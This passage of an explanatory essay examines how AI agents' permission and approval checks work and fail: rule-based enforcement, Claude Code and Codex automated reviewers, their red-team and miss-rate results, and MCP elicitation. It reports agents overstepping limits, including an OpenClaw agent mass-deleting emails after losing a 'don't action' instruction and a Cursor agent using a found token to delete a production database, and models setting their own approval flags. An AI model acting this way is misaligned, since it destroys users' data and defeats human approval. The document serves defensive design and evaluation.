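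*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo at a comparable level of task performance. Shi and colleagues are more critical, noting that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and affects how much the agent gets done. They designed Progent, so they have an interest in that comparison, but their first point is hard to dispute because developers can't simply switch CaMeL on in an existing single-model agent.

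Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL so that it can check a whole plan before any tool runs. One of their rules lets a security team's agent disconnect a computer from the network only with the incident response team's approval. If some path through the plan reaches that step without approval, a verification program reports the path, and the planning model can add the missing request. Code therefore enforces the requirement for human approval, instead of relying on the model to request it.

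### What fixed rules can't read

The main objection to relying only on outside checks is that rules can't account for what the user wants. Wang and colleagues use the example of an agent that proposes to delete every file ending in `.tmp` in a project folder. Whether that is safe depends on how the user works, which can't be determined from the file names. They also argue that nobody can list in advance every permission an agent will need, because new subtasks come up during the work. Saltzer and Schroeder described a related problem in 1975, writing that users will make errors if they have to translate their idea of protection into a radically different language.

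Claude Code and the coding tool Cursor let people write rules in plain language, but these rules are only advisory, so they don't solve this. Having a model turn the user's wishes into formal rules is more promising, though Wang and colleagues report that one such system, AgentSpec, found only about 71 percent of the rules it needed.

The security engineer replies that a rule can limit the damage without knowing the user's intent. Wang and colleagues, who favor human involvement, give the example of a rule that allows reading only inside `/project`, which takes an instant to check and needs no interpretation. The user has put their intent into the rule beforehand, when they were calmer than they would be in the middle of a task. A rule can also use facts that the user doesn't know. A rule against deleting any volume without a backup from the last 24 hours would have saved the customer records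 on volume 17, but a user who saw the number 17 in a dialog probably would not have saved them.

The reply doesn't cover requests that break no rule, such as booking leave for the wrong week. People are better than rules at catching harmless but unwanted actions like this one. Rules are better at catching actions that would be harmful whoever asked for them, so it is hard to see how either could replace the other.

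Most products use both. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 14 let users write policies, 15 asked for approval during a task, and 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders. They take this as evidence that human participation is more reliable than the alternatives, but products may use dialogs and settings only because they are easy to build.

### The survey of 21 permission systems

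Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, looked at a different set of 21 systems, almost all from research papers, that let individual users set an agent's permissions. (They also tested five commercial agents.) They found three recurring aims. Twelve systems aimed for little user effort, eleven for formal specifications with a precise logical meaning, and twelve for deterministic enforcement, but none combined all three. Of the twelve low-effort systems, five also had deterministic enforcement and two had formal specifications.

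Michael and Roesner think that a system with all three is achievable, and the overlaps make that plausible. The gap is still unsurprising, because writing a formal rule takes effort and skill from the user, and if a model writes it instead, the user may not know what it permits. They also found that no system had formally verified its enforcement code, so even the research designs closest to a reference monitor don't meet Anderson's third condition.

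Michael and Roesner count user approval as deterministic enforcement when the system asks the user to judge whether an action is allowed, and three of the twelve systems worked that way. The software is deterministic because it always runs the action if the user approves and blocks it if the user refuses, but the same user may approve a deletion one time and refuse an identical one later. ChatMCP's dialog would qualify under this definition even if the user had stopped reading it.

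## The case for letting a classifier answer most prompts

A confirmation dialog that always follows the user's answer is only as reliable as the user's attention. Companies that make coding agents have seen their users become less attentive, and they now favor an automated reviewer, a classifier or model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in the user's place. Users would then answer only the prompts that the reviewer passes on to them or that they have chosen to keep answering themselves.

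Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone proves little, since most commands are harmless and should be approved. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, which is more revealing, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Many people avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips them, and many users have written rules that approve any Python program in advance, which permits almost anything. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that people inside OpenAI also avoid prompts.

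Supporters therefore compare the classifier with what people do now, which is often to approve by reflex or turn the question off.

### How auto mode reaches a decision

Claude Code has an automated reviewer called auto mode. Suppose a user asks Claude to clear out old test data, and Claude writes a shell command that deletes volume 17. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes how auto mode handles such a command.

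First, ordinary code compares the command with the user's permission rules. A deny rule blocks it, an ask rule opens a prompt, and an allow rule usually lets it run, all without the classifier. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, such as those for any shell command or any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Narrow allow rules still apply, and they can let through a destructive argument that their author didn't foresee. A stricter setting sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, which makes the agent slower.

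If no rule applies, Claude Code approves read-only actions and most edits to files in the working folder, which the user can review later through version control. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to MCP tools. The command to delete volume 17 would also go to the classifier.

The classifier is a separate model, by default Claude Sonnet 5. When Claude Code itself sends the request, the classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls apart from simple lookups, and the project's file of standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an agent could write a persuasive defense of its own action and that planted instructions arrive in tool results. The classifier therefore never receives a label on volume 17 that falsely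 records the owner's approval, but it doesn't receive the genuine list of volumes either. It can't tell whether the agent read the number 17 in that list or made it up, and it can't learn about the customer records.

In the March 2026 design, the classifier worked in two stages. A fast filter gave a yes or no without reasoning, and erred toward blocking. The model reviewed an action again, this time with reasoning, only if the filter flagged it. A separate probe scanned incoming tool results for planted instructions and added a warning to what the agent read.

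Auto mode is client-enforced, like ChatMCP's dialog, except that a model answers instead of a person. This is true even when Anthropic's servers run the review, as they now do for many sessions, because the cloud host would still delete volume 17 for any other program with a valid key.

### What it blocks, and what the user can override

By default, the classifier blocks dozens of actions, including force pushes (which overwrite a shared code history), production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage and sending sensitive data to outsiders. One rule blocks the agent from deleting a stored resource that it didn't create in the session, unless the user named that resource. "Clear out the old test data" doesn't name volume 17, so the classifier should block the command. If the user then writes "delete volume 17", the rule no longer blocks the command, and the customer records are lost.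 The rule protects users when the agent guesses what they meant, but not when they don't know what the volume holds.

How firm a block is depends on the kind of rule behind it.

| Rule | What applies it | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Deny rule | Ordinary code, before the classifier | Nothing anyone writes in the chat |
| Ask rule | Ordinary code, before the classifier | The user's answer to the prompt |
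| `hard_deny` | The classifier | Nothing anyone writes in the chat |
| `soft_deny` | The classifier | A listed exception, or a user request for that exact action |

The built-in `hard_deny` rule covers data exfiltration, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. Users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The rule is written as absolute, but a model interprets it and can misjudge whether it applies. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in an organization's centrally managed settings. A developer can override a company's `soft_deny` entry by adding a personal exception.

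Users can also set limits in the chat. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the limit, whatever the agent concludes in the meantime. But the limit exists only in the transcript, so it may be lost when Claude Code condenses the history of a long session.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer route or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual prompts, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. Users can't change these thresholds. In an unattended run, Claude Code may have no way to prompt a user. The blocked action then doesn't run, and the agent continues with other work.

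Auto mode also encourages the agent to proceed without asking clarifying questions, which is a drawback when only the user knows the answer. For example, a classifier designed to detect harm is unlikely to block a request for three days of leave in the wrong week.

### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for the Team plan and recommended using it in isolated environments. On August 14 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported that day in *PSA* for the news site 9to5Mac. On October 22 Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the next week, which took it well beyond programmers.

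Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan unless the user or organization has chosen otherwise. However, sessions start with manual approval for organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

### Codex puts the sandbox first

OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, and Auto-review judges only requests to go beyond it, such as reaching a blocked website or editing a file outside the permitted folders. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

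The reviewer is a second Codex agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it receives tool outputs as well as the user's messages and the agent's visible updates. It can also look things up itself, though it rarely does. It might therefore notice from the list of volumes that volume 17 is not what the agent thinks it is. But planted text can reach it too, and Anthropic withholds tool outputs from its classifier to keep such text out.

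Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. In Claude Code, the user can always make the decision themselves by switching to manual approval and answering the prompt.

OpenAI's reviewer correctly denied 90.3 percent of synthetic examples of overeager behavior. It also denied 99.3 percent of synthetic prompt injections in three categories, but the rate fell to 90.2 percent when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say many of those misses weren't serious, and researchers often agreed with the reviewer. They also report that it approved 99.1 percent of real requests that users had approved. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100 percent on that test, so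 the figure measures convenience rather than safety.

### How often auto mode misses

Anthropic's March post reports that auto mode let through 17 percent of "real overeager actions". The classifier missed about nine of the 52 actions in the sample, and with so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The sample came from Anthropic employees' sessions and included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The figure also doesn't mean that 17 percent of the actions auto mode approves are dangerous, because almost all of an agent's actions are harmless.

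Anthropic accepted some of these misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. The fast filter alone missed 6.6 percent of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. On a separate set of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, the full system missed 5.7 percent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. Confirmation prompts are meant to establish whether the user agrees to a particular action, so the classifier is weakest at the part of the user's job that is hardest to replace.

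In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that weakness directly in April. They wrote 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted targets or the acceptable risk were not, and judged 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0 percent of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of the 253 were edits to project files, which skip the classifier by design, but the classifier also missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous actions it did review. It wrongly blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless ones.

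Ji and colleagues describe Anthropic's 17 percent as a rate on production traffic, but it comes from the 52 selected actions. They are right that the two results don't conflict, because they made their tasks ambiguous on purpose. Ordinary work contains fewer ambiguous tasks, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since April. Still, the request to clear out old test data is ambiguous in this way, and asking the user one question might settle what the classifier has to guess.

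The best evidence of improvement comes from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. In a two-week pilot, it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some of those that got through. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate across all the test sets fell from 12 to 7 percent, but those sets include attacks that Anthropic had seen. A set that Anthropic never had access to provides more convincing evidence. On that set, the revised classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed and missed about 2 percent of those the original had caught.

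These numbers and the March figure come from different test sets, so they don't show that misses fell from 17 to 7 percent. Anthropic also warns against reading 7 percent as the miss rate in ordinary use. Developers of such monitors still have to work out, among other questions, what it means for a user to authorize an action, according to Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026).

The results of a prompt injection test look better still, but they are weaker evidence of how well the classifier works. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The attacks succeeded 5.83 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review, though OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer. But even with permission checks turned off, only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded on average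 against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Tests of the classifier alone can't show whether people who use it suffer less damage, so Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had requested the action. At severity 7 or above, which includes deleting rows from a production database, 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

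This comparison is observational because Anthropic didn't assign people to a mode at random. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so its users or their employers had chosen it. Someone working on a live database might well have kept manual approval because the work was dangerous, and manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both checks were equally good. Differences in skill or task size could also skew the result in either direction. For example, auto mode allows longer runs, which give the agent more chances to do damage, so a comparison per action might favor auto mode more.

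The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, and caught every serious case, the two modes would have about the same overall rate of harm. If they flagged auto-mode sessions less often than manual ones, auto mode's advantage would be larger than the percentages suggest.

A model used as a grader could make the classifier's typical mistake of reading a vague request as permission. It would then record the resulting damage as something the user had asked for, and the case would be missing from the auto-mode total. Human graders who don't know which mode was used could test for this.

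The result shows no sign that handing approvals to a classifier increased serious harm, as critics might have expected it to. It is weaker evidence that auto mode caused the reduction, because users chose which mode to use. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers avoids this problem because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands, and it also favored auto mode.

### Objections to the reviewer

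Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product and benefits when agents run longer without stopping. It paid for the Trajectory Labs test, and Apollo's miss rates appear in Anthropic's post but not in Apollo's own account. However, Anthropic also published unflattering numbers, including the 17 percent, and brought in outsiders to attack the classifier. Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he asks for more independent confirmation, particularly on prompt injection. His request seems fair, since the independent test by Ji and colleagues gave by far the worst results, even allowing for its difficult tasks.

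Another complaint is that users may not know when a model is answering permission prompts for them. Michael and Roesner examined the ordinary Claude chatbot in May and June 2026 with its permissions set to "Needs approval". Claude sometimes acted without asking, for example by creating an email draft, apparently because an automated reviewer had approved the action. Users were not notified and couldn't turn this off without blocking the tool entirely. Codex handled this better. Its setting was visible and off by default, but it applied to every tool in the session at once.

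Claude Code's auto mode is also more open than the chatbot was. Its users can switch it off, print the built-in rules and look through a list of denied actions. But that list mostly helps them find harmless actions that the classifier stopped. A dangerous action that the classifier allowed by mistake looks like any other line in the transcript.

Security engineers have the more basic objection that a classifier gives no guarantee. When the preview appeared, Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that he still wanted a sandbox that restricts files and network connections deterministically. Trębacz and colleagues largely agree. They don't expect this kind of system to provide deterministic guarantees, and they warn that it doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

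Supporters can answer that a person clicking through prompts gives no guarantee either. That is a good reply to people who want the user asked about everything, but it doesn't answer the argument for a sandbox or a read-only key, which limit the damage when the reviewer is wrong. Codex uses a sandbox for this purpose, and its reviewer decides only whether an action may go outside it. Claude Code also has a sandbox that works with auto mode, but the user has to set it up.

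Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode for everything. In its March post, it calls the feature "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and in the August announcement it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is consistent with letting a classifier answer most prompts, but under the new default, people who need personal review have to ask for it instead of getting it automatically.

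Users can require confirmation for specific commands by writing an ask rule. With a rule for the cloud host's delete command, the user would be asked to confirm the deletion of volume 17, and auto mode would still handle the rest. But the rule matches only commands written in a particular form, and a user who believes the agent can reach only test data has no reason to write one.

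## Whether the action can go ahead without the user's approval

Asking the user, writing fixed rules and running a classifier all depend on the action waiting for the answer. In several cases from 2026 it didn't wait. One agent lost the instruction to ask, another reached a server by a route that had no dialog, and one application let an action through without opening the prompt its user had chosen. (People also switch prompts off, which is a separate problem.)

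### The instruction that disappeared

Fortune (2026) describes Summer Yue as a director of alignment and safety research at Meta. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and took orders through a messaging app. She asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent began deleting emails without her approval, and deleted hundreds, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Yue used her phone to tell it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and killed the processes.

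The only check here was an instruction in the chat. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Everything in an agent's session counts toward this limit, including each email it opens. According to *Beyond Compaction* (2026), when a session nears the limit, the program usually pauses the agent and has a language model summarize the transcript, and the agent then continues from the summary. The summary keeps only what the summarizing model selects as important at that moment. If it omits "don't action until I tell you to", the agent still has its task and inbox but no longer has the instruction to wait for approval.

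*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) recreated Yue's situation. An agent received a similar request, with an instruction not to act until told, and it obeyed before compaction. After compaction, the user prompted it to continue with the task, and in one example it deleted ten emails without approval.

Conditions like Yue's seem especially likely to be lost. In real coding sessions, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. One likely reason is that half-finished code still shows what the user wants built, while "don't touch the billing folder" may exist only in the chat. Ordinary benchmarks can easily miss this loss. When the researchers forced models with very long context windows to compact early, the models' task scores barely changed.

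Compaction is only Yue's own diagnosis. She had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files beforehand, but later said she might have missed something. Agents can also stop following an instruction that is still in the transcript. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites a study by Gamage in which agents obeyed prohibitions less as conversations grew longer, which Gamage attributes to diluted attention rather than deletion. Whatever the cause, no control between the agent and the mailbox required Yue's approval.

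After the incident, the agent wrote a rule into its memory file that it must get explicit approval before acting. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that text in that file effectively survives compaction. This makes the rule harder to lose, but it is still advisory because it works only if the model follows it.

### Why the stop messages failed

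At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept deleting.

OpenClaw had a stop command that ordinary code enforced. But OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the record of a later code change, shows that the program had recognized only `/stop` and six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The word had to be the entire message, so a bare "stop" should have ended the run, but "STOP OPENCLAW" counted as ordinary chat.

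OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (2026), documentation from January, describes a default setting that held new ordinary chat messages until the current run ended. If Yue's copy used that default, the model didn't receive her messages while it was deleting her emails. This explanation fits what happened, but it comes from the code and documentation rather than from logs of her session.

OpenClaw (2026) soon added all three of her phrases to its stop commands. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, newer versions also pass ordinary messages into a run by default, but only after the model's current tool calls finish. An ordinary message can stop the run only if the model acts on it, whereas a recognized stop phrase ends the run whatever the model does.

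Even a reliable stop command is a poor substitute for approval in advance, because it helps only if someone is watching and reacts before the agent completes the action.

### A token in an unrelated file

Yue's agent deleted emails using access she had given it. Two months later, a coding agent deleted a company's production database with access nobody had meant it to have.

The company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an agent in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete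 the volume with a single request. The volume held the live database. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's behalf that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Railway's programming interface (API) checked the token and ran the deletion, as it would for a request from any deployment script.

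Railway's web dashboard would have handled the deletion differently. Abdelwahab writes that a user who deletes a project there has to confirm it, that Railway then waits 48 hours, and that volume deletions "work the same way". He says explicitly that the API lacked the 48-hour window the dashboard gave users to undo a volume deletion. He only implies that the dashboard also asked for a confirmation that the API did not.

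Abdelwahab's earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes other protections in the dashboard. Railway's servers accepted a destructive change from the dashboard only if the user was an administrator and, on accounts that used two-factor authentication, had passed it. Railway then emailed the administrators, who could cancel the deletion before the 48 hours were up. These checks ran on Railway's servers, but they weren't fully server-enforced because they didn't cover the API.

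### What Railway recovered and changed

Crane published his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. He had restored a three-month-old backup. Customers were arriving to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of them, so he spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

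Abdelwahab and Tom's Hardware both report that Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. Crane had believed the recent backups were gone because Railway stored them in the same volume. According to Abdelwahab, the API's deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. He doesn't say which copy Railway used.

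Railway then changed the API to delay every deletion by 48 hours, and it now delays deleting the backups too. Abdelwahab doesn't mention a new confirmation step in the API, so an agent with a valid token can presumably still start a deletion without anyone's approval. But the customer now has two days to notice and undo it, which would have spared PocketOS most of the damage.

### What the agent wrote afterwards

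Crane gives a lot of weight to what he calls the agent's confession. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had violated every principle it was given. The answer is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can write a plausible but inaccurate explanation after the fact.

The rule the agent quoted prohibited destructive git commands, which alter a project's version history, unless the user explicitly requested them. Crane says this rule is consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules. Deleting a cloud volume isn't a git command, but the agent treated it as an even worse violation. When an instruction mentions only one kind of destructive action, the model has to infer whether it covers others.

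If PocketOS's agent really did guess wrong about staging, it made an honest mistake. Client-enforced prompts are supposed to catch such mistakes because a confused agent has no reason to look for another route. This agent looked for one anyway because it had met an obstacle, which makes the case for those prompts considerably weaker for agents that can search files and run commands.

A confirmation prompt in Cursor could still have stopped this deletion, since the agent sent its request from there. Crane quotes Cursor's claims about guardrails against destructive commands, but he doesn't say whether his settings required approval for each command. So it is unclear whether Cursor failed to show a required prompt, showed one that a user approved, or was set to run commands without approval.

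### Prompts that don't appear

Michael and Roesner found a less dramatic failure when they tested five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, the desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's ordinary chat, ChatGPT agent mode and Codex. They set up each one in a clean environment and, where the product allowed it, connected a test Gmail account or a folder. They repeated the same tasks under each permission setting, then withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent had lost access.

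Michael and Roesner found that Claude created an email draft without asking, even under the "Needs approval" setting. The browser's log showed that the application had marked the tool call `approvalRequired: false`. When they asked Claude why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. The log is better evidence because it records how the application treated the call. They reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

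The user had asked Claude to write an email, and an unsent draft does little harm, so it was reasonable to infer approval. But the "Needs approval" setting appeared to reserve that decision for the user. If software can infer approval, the setting means only that the user will get a prompt when the software determines that one is necessary.

In ordinary chat, ChatGPT required explicit approval for every action that a permission setting covered. In agent mode, it controlled a remote browser, for which Michael and Roesner found no permission settings. It freely accessed Gmail, for example, which needed permission in ordinary chat. The only requests for approval left were those that OpenAI had trained the model to make. OpenAI has since withdrawn agent mode, so this finding applies to a design rather than a current product.

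An earlier approval can also keep a prompt from appearing. Once a user had allowed Claude Cowork to delete files in a folder, Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke the permission within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but an older session still had it when reopened from the history.

These tests show that an expected prompt can fail to appear, but not how often. Michael and Roesner couldn't inspect the code, and companies change these products frequently.

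### Binding in the client, advisory to the server

A client-enforced prompt can be a strict check on the model but only advisory for the server. Inside ChatMCP, the model can't bypass the confirmation dialog, but the server would carry out the same tool call if no dialog had opened.

Calling a prompt "enforced" therefore means little without specifying the routes it covers. If an action has several routes, the user is only as well protected as on the weakest one the agent can use. Railway offers two other routes designed for agents, a chat assistant and an MCP server. Abdelwahab writes that the assistant holds all destructive operations for the user to review, and that the server has a fixed set of tools, so an agent can't "go rogue". That may be true of an agent that can act only through those tools, but these safeguards would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent had a token and a command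 line.

A client-enforced prompt can be adequate when the agent can act only through that client. A chatbot that reaches a mailbox through a single connector, for example, can't search a disk for keys. For a coding agent with a command line, other routes are much harder to rule out, and the user may not know that they exist, just as Crane didn't know that his token could delete a volume.

### Were the credentials to blame?

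One could argue that PocketOS's real problem was the token, not the missing approval. On Railway's forum, someone replied to sungkhum's post *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* that customers should be fine unless they keep a production key "in a random file".

This is partly right. Crane says he created the token only to add and remove web domains, yet it had access to his whole account. He claims that Railway's tokens can't be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but admits that Railway's token-creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. Under least privilege, the agent couldn't have used the token it found to delete the database, so the database would have been safe without an approval step.

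But the narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes are each limited to a workspace, project or environment. He doesn't describe any that permit only certain operations, although apps that log in on a user's behalf can have more detailed permissions. So a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the site's volume.

Better credentials also can't help when the action is within the account's rights but is still a mistake. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer had two conflicting volumes and used the API to delete the wrong one, which held the production data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee explained that the 48-hour delay applied only to the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". The customer was entitled to delete either volume, so a narrower token that still allowed the repair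 would have allowed the mistake too. The 48-hour delay would have helped, but a confirmation prompt might not have unless it showed what was on the volume.

Yue's agent needed only read access to make suggestions, and with a read-only credential it couldn't have deleted anything. If she had agreed to the suggestions, the agent would then have needed permission to delete. Granting that permission would itself be an approval check, and it would protect her only if the agent couldn't do this itself.

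### The refuse-or-skip test

A user can find out what kind of check a product has without seeing its code. The test requires a disposable target, such as an empty storage volume or a file made for the purpose, and a credential that permits the action. Without that permission, the server will reject the request for lack of access, and the user will learn nothing about the approval check.

To test refusal, the user asks the agent to delete the target and answers no at the prompt. The user then checks the service itself to see whether the target is still there, because the agent's report may be wrong. To test whether the prompt can be skipped, the user requests the same deletion through a route that doesn't show it, such as another client, the command line or the API.

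| Result | Kind of check |
|---|---|
| The target disappears after a refusal, or before any prompt appears | Advisory |
| A refusal protects the target, but the server deletes it by another route without approval | Client-enforced at most |
| The server won't delete the target by any route until someone approves | Server-enforced on the routes tested |

Tests in which the user refuses approval should be repeated because a model may behave differently each time. A check that fails in 14 percent of trials still has about a 5 percent chance of protecting the target 20 times in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 20 successes aren't enough to confidently rule out a failure rate that high. Some of the trials should also come late in long sessions. Yue's instruction worked for weeks on a small inbox, which probably never filled the context window.

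A single deletion without approval shows that the server doesn't require approval on that route. Failing to find such a route is much weaker evidence that approval can't be skipped, since the agent may find one that the user didn't try. PocketOS could have tested every tool in Cursor and still missed the token in the unrelated file.

If Railway's API now accepts a deletion without approval and schedules it for two days later, it still fails the test, because the deletion will go through unless someone cancels it. But the user has two days to do so, which makes this much safer than the immediate deletion that PocketOS experienced.

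## How a server can require approval, and what that leaves unsecured

A cloud host can refuse to delete a volume until someone approves the deletion. If every route to the deletion includes that check, an agent can't get around it with a token it has found. Verifying that a person gave the approval is hard, because the server receives only messages, and software can send any message that a person's click can produce.

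### A flag that the model fills in

The simplest design requires a `confirm: true` argument, but a model can set it without requesting anyone's approval. In Yao and colleagues' test, one model usually did this.

Replacing the flag with a secret code doesn't fix this. Suppose the server answers the first call with a preview of the deletion and a random code, and deletes the volume only when a second call returns the code. The model can read the code in the tool result and copy it into the next call. The preview might lead the model to reconsider, but the server still can't tell whether the user approved the deletion. The Model Context Protocol includes related advice about the identifiers that servers issue for things like shopping carts. On a server with user accounts, such an identifier is "a name, not a capability", so the server should check the caller's rights each time it receives the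 identifier.

### Form mode: the client returns the answer

MCP's elicitation feature lets the server put a question to the user instead of the model. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* describes two modes in the July 2026 version of the specification. In form mode, the server responds to the tool call with an `input_required` result, which contains a question and a small form. The client shows the form to the user, then sends the tool call again with the answer attached. For volume 17, the core of the second call might look like this:

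```json
{
  "name": "delete_volume",
  "arguments": { "volume_id": 17 },
  "inputResponses": {
    "confirm_delete": {
      "action": "accept",
      "content": { "delete": true }
    }
  }
}
```

The action is "accept" if the user submitted the form, "decline" if they said no, and "cancel" if they closed it without choosing. A server can reasonably ask again after a cancel and treat a decline as final.

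This is better than a flag because the client's code, not the model, is supposed to write the answer. The specification also requires the client to show which server sent the question, to offer clear ways to decline or cancel, and to let the user change the answer before sending it. But the server can't verify any of this. In Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers building agents on its platform, the developer writes the function that receives the server's question, shows it to the user and returns the response. A function that returned "accept" without showing the user the question would send the server the same message as a real approval. A developer might write one without bad intent, for example to keep an overnight run from stalling.

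Other software may handle the answer on its way back to the server. AWS's *Use elicitation with your AgentCore gateway* describes a gateway that forwards elicitation requests from servers to clients. A server behind such a gateway has to trust the gateway as well as the client.

A badly designed form can weaken the confirmation even when the client is honest. A server can supply a default value for each field, and clients that support defaults SHOULD pre-fill the form with them. If the default for `delete` is true, the user sees a box that is already ticked.

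Some clients don't support elicitation, and a server must not send a question in a mode that the client hasn't declared. The server's developer has to choose between refusing the action and running it without confirmation. Couchbase's *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls* has the database company's MCP server run the tool without confirmation if the client can't ask, so anyone can avoid the question by connecting a client that lacks the feature. At MongoDB, another database company, Lisle's *Add user consent for the critical operations* requested elicitation for deleting records, dropping whole databases and creating database users, along with a setting to turn it off. Such a setting is harmless if only an administrator can change it, but a coding agent may be able to edit the configuration of a server that runs on the user's own computer.

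A server that relies on approval for safety should refuse a request when it can't ask the user. Users of older clients then can't delete volumes through MCP, which will annoy them, but they can still delete them from the host's dashboard.

### URL mode: the user answers on the server's page

In URL mode, the server sends a link, and the user answers on a web page that the server controls. *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* (Barbettini and Dawson, 2025) proposes this mode for collecting passwords and other credentials, getting a user's permission to access a third-party service, and taking payments. It doesn't list approving a deletion, so using URL mode for approvals extends the design. MCP doesn't define what an approval page should contain or how long an approval should last.

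The extension is natural because both uses need to keep the client out of the exchange, so that it can't see a password or forge an approval. In URL mode, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the link. The server gets the user's decision from its own page, so a client can't forge an approval by falsely reporting "accept".

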